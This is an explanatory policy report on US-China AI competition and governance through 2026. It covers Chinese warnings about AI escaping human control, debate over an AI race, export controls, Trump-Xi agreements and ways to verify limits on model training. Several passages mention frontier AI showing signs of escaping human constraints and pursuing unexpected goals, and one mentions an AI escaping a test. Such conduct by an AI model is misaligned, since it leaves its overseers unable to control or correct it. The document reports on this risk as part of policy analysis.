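Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". A week later, Zhong Yan wrote that loss of control was a real risk, but blamed America's market-led approach for the OpenAI incident. Zhong Yan said the answer was better governance, not refusing to develop AI. Beijing dismissed American warnings in September as "fearmongering", and Chen's essay that month didn't mention human extinction. Yet China's latest AI safety framework warns that AI may begin to accelerate its own progress, as Thorbecke reports.

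The strongest warning came in a Qiushi essay on 16 November. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. The essay also warned that military AI shortens the time for decisions and that an algorithm's mistake could rapidly escalate a conflict.

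Readers disagree about what this means for policy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs notes that others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers understand the key term, 智能爆发, more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence that doesn't imply AI that keeps improving itself. But the surrounding text supports the stronger reading, since Qing Yuan says AI can improve itself and the most advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution.

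The sentence about survival is a small part of a long essay on global governance, much of which deals with fake videos, unequal access to AI, weak international rules and American export controls. Qing Yuan doesn't call for slower development, and recommends that countries begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. A government that thought AI might soon threaten human survival would probably want to discuss that threat first, unless it believed easier projects were the only way to build trust.

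The passage was deliberate, though. Qiushi's website published a condensed version on 27 November and kept the warning about human survival. The essay's call for AI to remain under human control also repeats Xi's language from July almost word for word. Chinese officials therefore now seem to be allowed to discuss extinction in an authoritative Party journal, which is significant even if no policy has followed. Mandatory tests for loss of control, with power to block a model that failed, would be better evidence of a policy change.

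After meeting Xi on 19 November, President Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's short official account adds few details, so it is too early to tell how much either side has promised.

### Does talk of a race help to cause one?

Critics say these warnings can help create the danger they describe. If American officials believe China is racing to AGI, they will fund a faster American effort and restrict Chinese access to chips. Chinese officials will see this as hostile and speed up their own work, which American officials will take as proof that they were right.

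Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of an AI race partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently. In 2021 an American national commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt and full of industry insiders, warned about China's progress and called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, tighter export controls and closer ties with commercial AI companies. Some of the people describing the race therefore stood to gain from it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that competition between the two countries has held back an international framework for AI safety.

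But American rhetoric can't be the only cause of the race. China's State Council adopted the goal of a first-mover advantage in 2017, four years before the commission's report, and companies in both countries had commercial reasons to compete. To show that rhetoric made the race worse, critics would need to identify decisions that officials would have made differently without it. Export controls are a good candidate, because China has responded to them with a major effort to make its own chips.

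Defenders of the warnings reply that ignoring a real programme is dangerous too. Remler says research and regulation have focused on American developers and given Chinese ones "a free pass". If nobody outside China tests its models, their users may not find out about a serious flaw until someone exploits it. And if analysts stopped reading Chinese research, governments would have to rely on guesses, which could increase fear.

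Both sides have a point, because a country can have a programme without being in a race. Hannas and Chang warned in 2021 that hype about AI "should not become the basis for fear and countermeasures", and Hannas and colleagues later said that asking who gets to AGI first is an unproductive way to frame the subject. But their claim about an ever-widening gap encourages that question, since it implies that coming second could be disastrous.

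Remler's approach avoids some of this difficulty. He criticises the "AI race" framing because rankings make policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. A test that shows a Chinese model can carry out a cyberattack gives defenders something to fix, whichever country is ahead.

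## What policies have been proposed, and does the evidence support them?

Since 2020 Hannas's team has asked American officials mainly for better information about Chinese science and more variety in AI research. Others want the United States to cut research ties with China, launch a crash programme to reach AGI first, restrict chip sales or negotiate limits on AI. These proposals rest on different findings, and some would undermine others.

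### A national centre for monitoring foreign science

In 2023 CSET called for a professional staff to track foreign breakthroughs through public sources. The staff would work in an institute shared by the federal government, universities and policy researchers, and would cover every breakthrough technology, not just Chinese AI. A 2020 version of the idea was called the National Science and Technology Analysis Center. In its December 2025 study, CSET added that such an effort should compare China's work with research elsewhere and test whether claimed achievements are real.

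The model is China's own system for collecting foreign science. CSET calls it the most comprehensive and advanced in the world, and says China regards open sources as its most productive kind of intelligence. One of the system's main organisations, the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, was founded in 1956 and gathers foreign journals, reports and patents for Chinese scientists and officials.

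China's system is only partly a good model for an American centre. Its collectors look largely for methods that Chinese laboratories and companies can use, so they succeed when someone builds something from what they find. An American centre would mainly provide warnings, so it would succeed if its forecasts came true. It would also need far fewer than China's 100,000 people. At an illustrative $150,000 per person per year, 100,000 people would cost $15 billion a year, while 200 would cost $30 million. The CSET team produced eight studies with a handful of analysts, so even a small centre could add a lot.

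The gaps in those studies are a good argument for the centre. The team had no American corpus for comparison, no error rate for its selection of papers and no record of forecasts from its watchboard trial. A larger staff could supply all three, but only if told to. A centre that Congress funds to look for foreign threats has an incentive to find them, so it should publish its false alarms along with its successes.

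American agencies have taken only small steps in this direction. In January 2023 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, asked for tools to track foreign science and called open-source data "an underutilized resource". The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested Chinese models, and Chan (2026) told Congress that it found them worse than American ones at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. These tests do part of the job CSET described, but they cover publicly downloadable models and don't extend to brain implants or a simulated city.

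At the end of 2025, CSET was still calling for "a broad monitoring effort" that would include allies, so it did not consider any existing effort adequate. Monitoring is the proposal that CSET's evidence supports best. It is cheap and useful whether or not China is close to general AI.

### Public money for other routes to general AI

In January 2025 Hannas and colleagues recommended government support for research on alternatives to LLMs. They compared American AI to a "monoculture", a farm with a single crop. If LLMs stopped improving, American companies might have nothing ready to replace them. They quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who said LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". They also argued that commercial pressure had already made it harder for American universities to study anything other than LLMs.

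The value of such a programme depends on the chance *p* that another route turns out to matter, the chance *q* that public money then makes the difference, and the value *V* of having that route in time. If the programme costs *C*, it is worth paying for when

p × q × V > C

These numbers are illustrative. If the programme costs $5 billion, having the new route in time is worth $500 billion, and *q* is 10 percent, the programme breaks even when *p* is 10 percent. If *p* is 20 percent, the expected benefit is $10 billion and the programme gains $5 billion on average. If *p* is 5 percent, the expected benefit is $2.5 billion and the programme loses $2.5 billion on average.

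Officials can improve the expected return by paying in stages. If the first $1 billion were enough to show whether the new route works, they could spend the other $4 billion only if it did. With *p* at 5 percent, the expected cost would fall to $1.2 billion, and the programme would then gain $1.3 billion on average. Real first stages are rarely so informative, but the principle is sound, and the China Brain Project applies it by reviewing projects halfway through.

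Developments since January 2025 have probably lowered *p*, because LLM-based systems have advanced much further than SpikingBrain or BIGAI's virtual child. But the case for public money doesn't depend on the alternatives being likely to win. According to Chan, four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, mostly on computing for AI. Another $5 billion for LLMs would increase that by less than 1 percent. That sum is more than 1,000 times the total brain-inspired AI grants that CSET found from China's main science foundation for 2018 and 2019, although its data were incomplete.

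American AI is also less of a monoculture than the farming comparison suggests. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known critics of LLMs, left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds world models. And China's example is a weak reason to diversify, because nobody knows how much the Chinese state spends on each approach.

Chan made a similar recommendation, although he thinks Chinese policymakers aren't pursuing AGI. He wants the government to give university researchers large amounts of computing power for work with no immediate commercial use, and he described current support, such as the National Science Foundation's ACCESS programme, as fragmented. Officials wouldn't have to choose the winning method in advance, as they would if they funded brain-inspired AI by name, but this approach would do less for research that needs robots or new kinds of chip.

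### Should research ties be screened or cut?

CSET's 2023 study supports contact with Chinese scientists who work on advanced AI. It recommends recording existing links between the two countries, deciding which matter most and encouraging those as a basis for talks on shared concerns, including AI safety. It also urges both governments to let each other see their research, on the grounds that hidden work leads to false assumptions and then to countermeasures.

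Their example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. By September 1961 American intelligence had concluded the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. By then the United States had sped up its own missile programmes.

This history supports the claim that secrecy causes serious mistakes, but it supports scientific exchange less clearly, because spy satellites corrected the American estimate, not meetings between rocket engineers. It is at least as good an argument for monitoring as for contact. Monitoring can also discourage contact, since a Chinese scientist may avoid American colleagues if an American agency is keeping a list of such friendships.

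Other Americans want far fewer links with China. In September 2024 the House Select Committee on China reported that almost 9,000 papers with American defence or intelligence funding had Chinese co-authors, and called for much tighter limits. Critics of these links often cite Zhu Songchun's career. Newsweek reported in 2023 that he had received at least $30 million in American federal grants while working at UCLA, before returning to China to direct BIGAI.

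Ending all research collaboration would probably do little to slow China, since only about 8 percent of the papers in CSET's own cognitive AI and BCI collections have an American co-author. A narrower rule could deal with the most worrying cases while ending far fewer collaborations. For example, a ban on work with the "Seven Sons" universities would have stopped only four of the 50 American collaborations in the BCI collection.

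Neither rule would have dealt with a case like Zhu's, because Zhu was employed in California at the time. Preventing such cases would mean restricting Chinese-born scientists inside the United States, which would be far more damaging. Chan pointed out that as many as half of the researchers represented at top AI conferences in 2022 were Chinese. Many work in American laboratories, and a policy that drove them away would give China the talent that the policy was meant to keep from it.

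So far the American government has chosen to narrow its ties with China. In December 2024 the two countries renewed their 1979 science agreement for five years but limited it to basic research and left out critical technologies such as AI. Unofficial contacts continue. Kelly and Beall, in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe quiet meetings in Shanghai and Beijing to find common ground on the risk of losing control of AI.

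### A "Manhattan Project" for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The government would sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and give their supplies the highest priority in defence procurement.

The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had offered little evidence that China was racing to AGI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang criticized the strategy itself in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), arguing that China wouldn't wait for the United States to gain a decisive advantage and might sabotage the project first. Schmidt had led earlier calls for more military spending on AI, so the criticism didn't come only from people who dislike competition with China.

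It is also unclear what the programme's funding would add. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money, and the four companies plan to spend more than 20 times the latter figure in 2026. American AGI research has plenty of money but could run short of electricity. Chan told Congress that data centres may need about 9 percent of American power by 2030, and recommended faster permits and more electrical equipment. Those measures would help American developers and would not require the government to declare a race.

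The Trump administration also likened the urgency of its Genesis Mission to that of the Manhattan Project when it launched the mission in November 2025. But the Genesis Mission aims to use AI to speed up scientific research rather than to build AGI.

CSET's 2023 study argues that an unrestrained race is risky, but so are limits that only one country adopts, agreements that nobody can verify, and ethical rules that only one side follows. The evidence on Chinese policy supports its caution about racing, since general AI looks more like one line of research among many than a crash programme.

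Its warning about one-sided limits is a reasonable objection to a long pause but a poor one to ordinary regulation. The best public Chinese models are about three to ten months behind American ones, so a one-year American freeze would probably let them catch up, but a month of compulsory safety tests would not.

### Export controls on chips

The United States already tries to slow Chinese AI by restricting the chips it runs on. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* cites the historian Chris Miller, who traces the 2022 controls to officials' belief that advanced chips would drive AI progress. At the time, many experts thought better AI would come mainly from more data, larger models and more computing power.

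This reasoning is hard to reconcile with Hannas's warnings. If China could reach general AI with a brain-inspired method that needs few chips, export controls would do little to stop it. The controls are likely to work only if LLMs, which need huge numbers of chips, are still the main route. An official can support both policies as insurance against different outcomes, but evidence that supports one often weakens the case for the other.

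Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short term but have encouraged China to build its own chips. Chinese chips had 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90 percent before 2023. Some of this change would have happened even if Chinese companies had made no more chips, because banning the leading product raises its competitors' share. The expected growth in production is better evidence that China is building more of its own. Huawei plans to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, although each is well behind Nvidia's best.

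As of December 2026, the United States still restricted China's access to the most advanced chips and the machines for making them. But President Trump had allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful older chip, in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds, according to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026). After the May summit, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described this as part of a wider easing, in which China suspended its own controls on rare earths until November.

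The United States tightened the rules again in November, when the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Remote access matters because a Chinese company can rent chips in another country without importing any. The article also says that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. If that is roughly right, better enforcement could matter more than new restrictions.

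Whether the United States should sell chips to China depends partly on when general AI will arrive. If it is two years away, denying China computing power now could be decisive, and better Chinese chips in 2035 would matter little. If it is 20 years away, the United States might do better to keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia. Brookings uses this argument to defend looser controls. But dependence requires China's cooperation, and Chinese officials have limited imports to protect domestic chipmakers.

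Analysts at CNAS criticise the H200 decision for giving away a key American advantage, and want tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Tighter controls would target China's main bottleneck, since Chan says Chinese factories are struggling to produce enough advanced chips. They would also give China more reason to develop its own chipmaking machines. A laboratory in Shenzhen has already built a prototype of the most advanced type of machine, though commercial use is probably years away.

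### What have Trump and Xi agreed?

The two governments have also begun to talk about AI. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, but American descriptions of what they agreed on are usually more ambitious than Chinese ones.

| Meeting | What the Americans announced | What the Chinese announced |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks about "possibly working together for guardrails" | Better communication on AI risks |
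| Washington, September | A regular dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for AI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | A plan to develop joint guardrails; people always involved in military decisions that use AI | A call by Xi for coordination on AI risks and human control of AI |

The Chinese entry for May is the least certain. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) lists better communication on AI risks among the results of the first two meetings, but does not say which meeting produced it or which side announced it. Trump's account of May was also vague. When asked what kind of guardrails he meant, he said "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026).

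The September agreement was more concrete. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the incident channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications. But the White House didn't define an "incident", as *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes. Without a definition, an official who learns that an AI has escaped a test might not know whether to use the channel. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

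RIA Novosti reported that Trump announced the joint guardrails on 20 November, but Xinhua's Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention them. In that account, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump proposed cooperation on "super intelligence". The only agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The accounts don't contradict each other, but China has not publicly confirmed the promise that Trump described.

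The understanding on military AI is just as unclear. As Scott Bessent describes it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), it covers every military decision that uses AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a narrower rule about major strikes and notes that neither side has explained how it would work. An outsider also could not easily check whether an officer had considered a decision before approving it.

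### Could anyone verify an agreement?

Limits on large LLMs would be easier to verify, because training them takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could then check the records from a sample of chips against what the developer had declared.

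Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If 1 percent of the chips in a data centre had taken part in a forbidden training run, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. Sampling works only if the inspectors know about the data centre and the chips' records are hard to fake. It would also miss a small brain-inspired project that needed few chips, so the alternatives CSET worries about are the hardest kind of research to cover by treaty.

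Some agreements need much less trust. A hotline, for example, is useful even if each side suspects the other of cheating. Chan suggests common safety protocols and shared warnings about suspicious use, because an attacker could split a job between American and Chinese models so that neither company saw the whole plan. Each country would benefit from such warnings without limiting its own research. CSET's objection to agreements that nobody can verify doesn't apply to these measures.

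Combining talks with pressure is harder. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire recommends narrow discussions alongside "maximum pressure". Chinese officials may see little reason to help a country that is trying to hold back their industry, though the September channel shows that some cooperation is possible while export controls remain. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident and naming officials on each side to receive reports would be a modest result, but both governments could start using it immediately.
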